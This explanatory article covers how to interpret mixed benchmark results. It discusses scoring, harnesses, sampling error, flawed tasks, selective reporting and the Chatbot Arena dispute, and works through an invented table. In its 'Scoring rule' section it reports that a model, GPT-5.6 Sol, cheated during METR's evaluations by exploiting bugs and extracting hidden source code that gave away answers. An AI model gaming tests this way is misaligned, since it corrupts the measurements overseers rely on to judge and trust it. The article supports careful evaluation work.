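# Mixed benchmark results as evidence of a capability trend

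## What a mixed benchmark table shows and what it leaves open

Developers of AI models publish test results with most major releases, generally as a table. Each row stands for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each column for a model: the new one, the same developer's earlier one (its predecessor) and a few competitors. Some of these tables are lopsided. The one that Google published with Gemini 3 had the new model ahead on nineteen benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recounts. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself and collects results from elsewhere.)

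In other tables, the new model has the best known score on some benchmarks and trails on the rest, a pattern called a mixed profile below. Readers can take a mixed profile as a sign that the developer is slipping or as further evidence that AI is advancing fast, and some rows will support each reading. The same few columns of numbers bear on two different quantities, a model's place in a ranking and the change in ability over time.

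### What goes into a score

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines benchmarks as standardised assessments of specific capabilities or tendencies. Their formats vary. GPQA Diamond, the running example in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The score is the share a model gets right, so random guessing would score about 25%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from popular Python projects. The model edits the code, and a fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

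A percentage in a benchmark table depends on how testers count success over repeated attempts. Models answer differently from run to run, so testers often give them several attempts at each task. If a model solves a task in 75% of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both measures and pass@1, the rate of success on the first try. All three can be reported as percentages, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one was used.

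A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, words the instructions, supplies tools such as a file editor, limits the time or computing power the model may use, and collects the answers. Anthropic separates the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model act over many steps, but either one can change a score. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the agent software makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. There is no settled standard for harnesses. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that the US standards institute NIST ran until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

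Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, puts the dependence into a formula. The paper is about image processing, but the formula carries over. A reported score is

$$S(F; B, \Pi, T, C)$$

where $F$ is the system under test, $B$ the benchmark with its tasks and metric, $\Pi$ the evaluation protocol, $T$ the procedure by which the developer tuned and selected the system, and $C$ the resources it was allowed. A table cell gives $S$ for one $F$ and one $B$. The other three terms are in the footnotes, if they are anywhere, and two scores that differ in any of them are not strictly comparable.

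The state of the art (SOTA) is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. Qiu calls it "a relation, not a property", since a system is state of the art only with respect to a dataset, a metric, a budget and a day. The day matters because the top score changes often. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (2021), a study of one leaderboard for document search, describes how a higher score regularly displaces the top one and someone announces a new SOTA. Readers may also take the phrase to imply more than a top score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, lists a sizeable margin, wins on most tasks and a ranking that survives small changes to the test, all of which require statistical tests to establish.

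### The ability behind the score

People care about benchmark scores mostly because the scores are supposed to indicate a capability, which is distinct from the score itself. They use a machine's answers to those particular 198 science questions to judge whether it can do science, and have no need for the answers themselves.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a definition from the philosophical literature, on which a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By this definition, a model may have a capability and still fail a test because the instructions were unclear or a tool crashed, so a low score does not prove that the capability is missing. The definition also requires reliability, which a single lucky success does not show.

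A benchmark can only collect indirect evidence of a capability, because no one can observe a capability directly. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, builds this point into its method. The quality of the evidence depends on whether the designers knew what they wanted to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they claimed to measure or did not define it, and slightly under half came with neither an argument nor data to show that they measured it. The paper concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, which seems to go further than the review does. Without a definition, it is unclear what a rising score means, but the score may still measure something real.

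### A running example

The following table is invented. It gives percentage scores on ten benchmarks for a new model N, its best rival R (a single model from another developer) and N's predecessor P. Suppose that no fourth model has a higher published score on any benchmark, so the higher of N's and R's scores is the state of the art.

| Benchmark | N (new model) | R (best rival) | P (predecessor) |
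|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 94 | 90 | 78 |
| Research maths | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Graduate science | 91 | 92 | 84 |
| Code repair | 79 | 81 | 68 |
| Terminal tasks | 58 | 66 | 41 |
| Computer use | 62 | 57 | 40 |
| Abstract puzzles | 63 | 45 | 18 |
| Expert exam | 57 | 64 | 44 |
| Multilingual questions | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| Long documents | 86 | 83 | 71 |

Terminal tasks are jobs done by typing commands to a computer, and computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen.

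N ranks first on five of the ten rows: contest maths, research maths, computer use, abstract puzzles and long documents. It ranks above P on all ten. Reporting only the first count would give a very different impression of N than reporting only the second, though both are accurate.

### Four questions for one table

Readers bring at least four questions to a table like this, often without separating them:

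- Is N the best model available?
- Has N improved on P?
- Is the field as a whole improving?
- Has the underlying ability grown?

Whether N is the best model depends on how its scores compare with R's and on what someone wants the model for. A company that needs terminal work done would choose R, which scored 66 to N's 58, while one that needs research mathematics would choose N. Judging which model is best overall requires a way to weight the rows, which the table does not include.

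N's gains over P range from 2 points on multilingual questions to 45 on abstract puzzles, and they do not depend on how the rival, R, scored.

For the field as a whole, the natural measure is the curve of record scores over time, which *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) calls the "SOTA front". A single release adds at most one data point per benchmark to that curve. If R was already out when N appeared, then N pushed the front forward on its five winning rows, for example from 38 to 48 on research maths, and left it unchanged on the other five. On code repair, N scored 11 points higher than its predecessor P, but the best score anywhere stayed at 81, so N's developer was catching up. Conversely, R and its makers may be moving the front quickly on terminal tasks, which a count of N's first places would miss. Results below the front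 also matter, according to the 2022 paper, because a model that sets no record may still be cheaper to run, easier to interpret or more versatile.

The question about underlying ability is the hardest, and more rows of the same kind would not settle it. Qiu arranges scientific claims on a ladder. The lowest rung is the claim that a system obtained a certain score, and the second is the claim that it beat specified competitors under matched conditions. Higher rungs are claims about why it won, whether the gain survives on independent tests, and whether it amounts to progress on the real problem. Qiu thinks a leaderboard normally supports claims no higher than the second rung. N might have gained on all ten benchmarks because it is more able in general, or because its developer trained it on tasks similar to those in each benchmark, and the table would look much the same either way. Epoch AI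 raises the second possibility about real models, which do tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, and leaves the question open.

One could check the benchmarks against each other, since two tests of the same ability should rank models alike. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, but warns that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so the older test used for comparison may be invalid too.

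### Rank and level

A first place is a rank at one date, and it depends on who else is in the race. A trend is a change in level over time. The two can move in opposite directions, and it takes only two lines of invented scores on one benchmark to show it:

| | Developer A's newest model | Developer B's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| March | 70 | 65 |
| September | 80 | 84 |

Developer A improved by ten points and lost first place.

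Epoch AI lists dated results, running to September 2025, on several benchmarks, including SimpleBench, a set of common-sense problems that are easy for people and hard for models. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its 53% was the highest score on the list among models then available, one point above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in August but ranked fifth, because by then a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 62%, xAI's Grok 4 61%, and two of Anthropic's Claude models 60% and 59%.

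GPT-5 had the same kind of mixed profile as the model in the running example. It beat o3 on all four benchmarks for which the same list has scores for both OpenAI models, but it ranked first on only two of them. It was first on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with 25% against o3's 10%, and on a test of visual physics, with 66% against o3's 52%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 85%, above o3's 82% but below Grok 4's 87%.

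A model's rank can also rise without any change in its capability. For example, a model ranks first by default on a benchmark that no competitor has tried.

Leaderboards add to the confusion because they reward only rank. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues formally that a gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it raises the model's rank. In graduate science, P scored 84 and N scored 91, but by that measure the seven-point gain doesn't count because both models rank below R. Yet that gain is the relevant evidence for whether models are getting better at science questions, and the one-point gap between N and R hardly matters.

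Level is also hard to judge because benchmark points are not units of ability. N gained 45 points on abstract puzzles and 2 on multilingual questions, but this does not mean that its ability at puzzles grew more than twenty times as much. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post whose writer admits to no real background in statistics, explains that most scores lack natural units, so the slope of a line through them partly reflects how the test-makers happened to spread their tasks over easy and hard. All three models score between 88 and 91 on the multilingual benchmark, so it may be near saturation, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines as the state in which differences in score can no longer separate models of different capability. The two-point gain there might hide a large improvement, or might be noise.

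Reaching a judgement from the table therefore takes several steps. The reader first checks what each row compares and how the developer chose the benchmarks, then counts first places and measures margins. Next, the reader compares N with earlier models on identical tests, measures the trend across years in which the benchmarks themselves change, and infers the underlying ability from the strong and weak results.

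## Checking what each row compares

N's lower score on terminal tasks (58 to R's 66) counts against N only if the gap is larger than chance would produce and both scores come from the same test, run and scored in the same way. A reader can use the published scores and the number of tasks to check whether chance could explain the gap. Checking that the tests match requires reading the footnotes and sometimes auditing the tasks.

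### Number of tasks and sampling error

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better, without testing whether the gap could be noise. Testing it takes little arithmetic. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, each of them either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

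$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant, because two equally good models would differ by that much only 5% of the time.

If the terminal benchmark has 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points for N's score, 4.7 for R's, and 6.8 for the difference between them. N's 8-point deficit is then about 1.2 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from 21 points behind R to 5 points ahead. If the graduate science benchmark has 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the 1-point deficit there is about 0.4 standard errors.

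Miller gives an example of mixed results for two fictional models on three benchmarks. One of them, Dreadnought, wins on two benchmarks by 3.1 and 2.7 points and loses on the third by 2.5. Only the loss is statistically significant, even though the table makes Dreadnought look like the better model. The loss comes from a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, while one of the wins comes from a coding test with 164.

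The other win comes from MGSM, a multilingual test whose 2,500 questions are translations of the same 250. A model that fails a question in one language will often fail it in another. Miller found that allowing for this raised a real model's standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The multilingual row in the running table may have the same problem.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these formulas understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, which would include the terminal one. Where a developer does publish error bars, the reader has to find out what they represent, because a 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side as one standard error. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that most error bars have no clear label.

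Small gaps on real leaderboards are often not statistically significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four statistical tests to seven pairs of models that scored within 2 points of each other on a public leaderboard. All four tests found no significant difference for six of the pairs, and their results differed for the seventh.

### Comparing the models question by question

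N and R attempted the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The formula for a difference leaves out this correlation because it treats the two models' scores as if they came from different sets of tasks.

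Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't show which is better. Suppose N and R both solve 50 of the 100 terminal tasks, R alone solves another 16 and N alone another 8. This matches their totals of 66 and 58 and gives a correlation of 0.5. The models then differ on only 24 tasks, and the standard error of the difference falls from 6.8 points to 4.8. N's deficit becomes 1.7 standard errors, which is still inconclusive (24 tosses of a fair coin split 16 to 8 or more unevenly about 15% of the time). With a correlation of 0.7, the deficit would be 2.1 standard errors, and N would be clearly behind.

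A table of totals doesn't show the correlation, so a reader needs either the result on each task or a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a question-by-question difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For terminal tasks, that means 4.9 points, very close to the 4.8 in the example.

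### What repeated runs add

Whether running each task several times narrows the error depends on where the noise comes from. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a score over $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{k}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in the model's success rate from task to task, and $\mu_w$ is the average randomness of its answers to the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the $\mu_w$ term.

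Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. Unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. Repetition helped little because, on about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. In the resulting ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models still could not be told apart statistically.

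Wang found a much larger benefit from repeated runs when comparing two models question by question. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, the simple formula gives a standard error of 6 points for the difference between two models that each solve about half. Pairing the questions reduces it to 4, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to 1 or 2. The two findings seem compatible, because pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, which repetition can't reduce, and leaves mostly randomness in the answers. Zhou and colleagues also used a sampling setting that makes answers less random than is common in such work, so repetition had less randomness to remove.

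Repeating a benchmark's questions is no substitute for adding new ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of AIME25, a 30-question mathematics test that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis ran ten times per model. An analyst who treats the 300 answers as 300 separate questions will get unreliable results. Under that method, if every rerun produced the same answers, adding reruns could make any small lead look significant.

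### Harness and effort

Using sampling error to compare two models' scores assumes that both models took the same test under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a mathematics benchmark, sets several such conditions. A model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), but after 660,000 it has to submit an answer.

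Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. If N's developer ran N at its highest setting and copied R's score from a run at a lower one, the row compares settings as well as models. Testers can't always keep conditions uniform, even when they want to. Zhou and colleagues set an output limit of 4,096 tokens, but their requests to one Google model had a limit of 16,384, and one OpenAI model didn't accept their sampling settings.

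Internet access can matter more than either. SWE-bench Pro takes its coding tasks from the history of real software projects, so a project's records may contain the original solution. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the coding company Cursor closed off those records and restricted internet access. This account is second-hand and should carry limited weight, but a 14-point change would exceed every gap between N and R except the one on abstract puzzles.

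The best remedy is for one tester to run every model. CAIS, a safety organisation, does this for SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Failing that, a reader should look for a note on who produced each score and at what setting. Without one, a small gap between scores means very little.

### Scoring rule

Two testers can watch a model do the same things and still report very different scores. METR, which evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model succeeds on half of the time.

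METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

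Sol's rank also depends on the choice of rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead. The second comparison is fair only if METR rescores the other models the same way. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

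METR also thinks that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers with the same scoring rule could still get different results because their harnesses differ.

### General models and specialised systems

The best published score on a benchmark may come from a system built specifically for it. Such a system might generate many answers and take a majority vote, or check each candidate before submitting it. Wang points out that voting and checking change a model's expected score, while averaging its score over several runs does not. If N answers once and the other system votes over a hundred answers, N's lower score may be due more to the other system's extra computation than to a difference between the models.

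In the running table, R is a single model, so this problem arises only if its developer wrapped it in such a system for some rows. Giving different systems the same resources is one way to make them comparable. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems on which every AI system works within a fixed budget. A specialised system may still win, but not by spending more than the others.

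### Faulty tasks

Matching test conditions doesn't help if the tasks are flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems described earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

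That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score at most 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. On a benchmark like this, the gap between N's 79 and R's 81 on code repair might depend on which model guessed more of the hidden requirements.

A model's training data may also have included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem description didn't state, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release history in its written reasoning. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

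OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final check by a researcher flagged 27.4% of them, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some faults make a task too hard, while others make it too easy because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

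FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its questions. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and cautiously estimated that 10% had errors. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338.

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, the correction raised all the scores but left the rankings broadly similar. So the old version may have ranked models reasonably well even though it was a poor measure of how many problems each could solve. A row that compares N's score on the corrected version with R's score on the old one would favor N, because the correction itself raised scores.

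Researchers can look for suspect questions without auditing every one by hand. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the questions on which stronger models do barely better than weaker ones have wrong answers in the answer key. This method requires question-by-question results from many models, which a release table doesn't include.

### Room below the ceiling

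Models can't lead by much on a benchmark that is near saturation. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, scored 15 benchmarks on how well they separate 11 models of very different sizes. The mathematics benchmark AIME 2024 got 0.74, with model scores ranging from 0 to 53%. MATH-500, where model scores ranged from 49 to 87%, got only 0.16, and the researchers suspect a ceiling effect.

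R scored 92% on graduate science. By the simple formula, N would need about 97% on 198 questions to be clearly ahead. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97%, so N would have to make no mistakes to show a clear lead.

### Sorting the rows

After these checks, each row falls into one of four groups. If the conditions match, the row is a clear lead or deficit when the gap exceeds about two standard errors, and a tie when the gap is smaller. If the conditions don't match, or too many tasks are faulty, the row is unreadable whatever the size of the gap. The table below sorts six rows of the running example, using the simple formula and invented task counts.

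| Benchmark | Tasks | N minus R | Gap in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | 100 | +18 | 2.6 | Clear lead |
| Expert exam | 2,000 | −7 | 4.5 | Clear deficit |
| Terminal tasks | 100 | −8 | 1.2 | Tie |
| Graduate science | 198 | −1 | 0.4 | Tie |
| Contest maths | 50 | +4 | 0.7 | Tie |
| Research maths | 300 | +10 | 2.5 | Unreadable if only N took a corrected version |

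N trails R by more on terminal tasks than on the expert exam, but only the exam gap counts as clear, because the exam has twenty times as many questions. The terminal result counts as a tie, but the models may still differ in ability. R is probably the better choice for terminal work, and results for each task might show whether it is.

Some differences will also cross the two-standard-error threshold by chance. Even if N and R were equally good at everything, at least one of ten independent rows would cross it about 40% of the time.

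The doubts about N's weak rows also apply to its first places. It leads on contest maths by two problems, 47 to 45, and its 10-point lead on research maths could come from a better answer key.

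## Finding out how the benchmarks were chosen

N's developer chose the ten rows of the running table, and the checks on sampling error and test conditions don't cover that choice. Accurate, well-matched comparisons can still mislead if the developer chose them based on their results. N's five first places could be half of the benchmarks its developer ran, or a quarter.

### Who chooses, and when

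The first selection happens when benchmark makers decide which tasks to include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how, once models have solved a benchmark, researchers mostly stop paying attention to it, and its makers or someone else often release a harder version. SQuAD, a reading test, got a second version after models reached human scores on the first. Makers who want a test to last therefore have a reason to favour tasks that current models fail. A new model looks weaker on such a test than it would on ordinary tasks of the same kind.

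Suppose a benchmark's maker writes 1,000 questions, tries them on an existing model that solves 600, and keeps only the 400 it failed. That model now scores 0%. A second model, which would also have solved 600 of the original 1,000, solves 120 of the remaining 400, or 30%, if the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5. Both models score well below the 60% they would have scored on the full set, and the second looks far better than the first, though the two are equally good. So it is worth finding out which models the maker used to filter the questions. If R was one of them and N was not, part of N's lead comes from the filter.

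Developers decide which benchmarks to run, and then which results to publish. If they choose which results to publish based on the scores, that is selective reporting, and it makes the new model look better than the full results would.

Leaderboard operators also choose which tests count, which models to list and when to remove them. Those choices can help or hurt a model.

### Running twenty benchmarks and printing ten

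The effect of selective reporting is easy to calculate for two equally good models that never tie, if each benchmark is like the toss of a fair coin. On ten benchmarks fixed in advance, the chance that one particular model wins eight or more is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%$$

Now suppose the model's developer runs twenty benchmarks and prints ten. It can show eight wins whenever the model has won at least eight of the twenty, which is fewer than half. The chance of that is

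$$1-\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{i=0}^{7}\binom{20}{i} \approx 87\%$$

Even a few extra benchmarks make a large difference:

| Benchmarks run | Chance of being able to print 8 or more wins out of 10 | Chance of being able to print 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 19% | 2% |
| 15 | 50% | 15% |
| 20 | 87% | 59% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 98% |

Results on real benchmarks are correlated, unlike independent coin tosses. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, pooled nine leaderboards with 118 models and 114 benchmarks and found that eight statistical dimensions account for 90% of the variation in scores. A model that does well on one chemistry test, for example, usually does well on another. This makes lopsided results more common even without selection, but selection would still make a big difference. If benchmarks came in pairs that always had the same winner, the chance of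 at least eight wins on ten fixed benchmarks would rise to 19%, and the chance of having at least eight wins to report after running twenty would fall to 83%.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) made a deliberately bad method look good by choosing which datasets to report. They maintain a collection of datasets for sorting time series, such as heartbeat recordings, into classes. Their method throws away the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard technique to the rest. They wrote a mock report, containing only true numbers, in which the method beats the standard technique on all 20 datasets shown. On the full collection of 85, it won on 19 (counting only improvements of at least 1%) and lost or drew on 66. On one dataset missing from the mock report, accuracy fell by 23%.

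### What a printed loss means

A table that includes some losses is not proof of candour. A developer who prints every win will still print losses if it runs out of wins before the table is full. Under this kind of selection, each printed loss is a sign that the developer left out more losses. If such a developer ran twenty benchmarks and shows eight wins and two losses, its model lost twelve of the twenty. By the same reasoning, N's five wins and five losses would mean that N lost fifteen.

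Developers also report losses on some benchmarks because readers expect to see those results. Dehghani and colleagues found that all the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models reported results on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Reviewers ask for the established benchmarks. A developer might therefore report a loss on a famous coding benchmark but leave out three losses on obscure ones.

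R's 7-point lead on the expert exam is unlikely to result from choosing rows to flatter N, since that would tend to remove N's deficits. The lead is good evidence that N is behind on that exam, but it doesn't show how N did on benchmarks outside the table.

### How often a different list gives a different winner

The coin-toss calculation assumes two equally good models. With real models, the effect of choosing tests depends on how much the models' strengths differ from task to task.

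Dehghani and colleagues coined the phrase "benchmark lottery" for how a method's apparent superiority can depend on which tests the field happens to use. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and averaged them over every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Many of the models were variations on a common design, so small differences could reorder them. The order of two very different models might be more stable.

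The same researchers looked at the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tasks they list. They also report four rankings that each leave out one task, and a different model came first in two of them.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested how much deliberately choosing datasets could change which forecasting methods look best. They ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets, then searched for small sets of datasets that would rank each method first. With four datasets, they could present 46% of the methods (6 of the 13) as the best and 77% as one of the top three. With three, they could present more than half as the best. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending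 on the dataset, but still came first on a set of six.

These figures show what deliberate cherry-picking could achieve, since there are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13 and the search kept the most favourable for each method. They don't measure how often researchers cherry-pick. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, so longer lists offer some protection.

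The mix of questions inside a benchmark also affects models' scores and ranks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) uses *BenchHub*, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject, skill and other attributes. The researchers built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and matching the subject mix of each of two existing evaluations. They repeated this 100 times and tested 15 open-weight models. Changing the mix moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5 points in Korean, and by up to 7.25 points. The broad order of the models stayed the same, but a model's ranks differed significantly in about 53% of the comparisons between two mixes.

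On four rows of the running table, N and R are within 3 points of each other. A different mix of questions could reverse some of those results, although it would often move both models' scores in the same direction and change the gap less than the scores themselves. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to its mix of questions. The knowledge test MMLU consists mostly of questions on the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

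A short list can still be fair if the people choosing it don't look at the results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected datasets only by features of the data, such as size. In time-series classification, five of 112 datasets gave almost the same ranking of models as the full set (rank correlation 0.95). In recommender systems, with 30 datasets, their methods did little better than picking at random. So ten rows may be plenty for judging a model, depending on the field and the selection method.

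### The Chatbot Arena dispute

A developer can also select favorable results without dropping any benchmark, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the score of the best one. This practice led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings.

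Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that some developers tested several unnamed versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. To find these versions, the researchers ran a script from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 match-ups and asked each model who had trained it. They counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

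Picking the highest of several noisy ratings gives, on average, a rating that is too high. Singh and colleagues estimate the expected gain from testing $m$ versions as

$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard error of one version's rating, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the real spread in quality among the versions. For 50 identical versions, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is zero and the gain is 17.7 points. In a simulation with 20 versions of differing quality, the gain was about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions, which doesn't match.)

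The researchers also ran two live tests. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. In the second, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the first gap is about 1.1 standard errors and the second about 2.2. The gap between the identical copies could be due to chance, but a developer allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from it.

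In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The 17.7 figure is higher partly because its formula gives an upper limit. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 14 points in this case.

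The larger disagreement is about versions that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note from the operators' side, objects that the original simulation mixed up luck with real differences in quality. On this view, helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. That seems right for someone deciding which model to use, since voters do prefer the released version, but it is less convincing as a defence of using the ranking to compare developers. One company's rating may be the best of 27 attempts while another's comes from only one, and Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way.

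LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The label would warn readers that a score might be high by luck, but some developers would still get more attempts than others. To deal with that, Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish the results of all private tests and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

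The dispute also covered which models the Arena shows. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in match-ups, although the operators had officially retired only 47. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the match-ups they sampled, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The researchers argue that this gives large companies more data to train on. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

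Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The count of private versions and the formula for luck don't depend on which side one trusts. But the gain from real differences between versions depends on how much they vary in quality, which outsiders can't observe.

### Looking for missing rows

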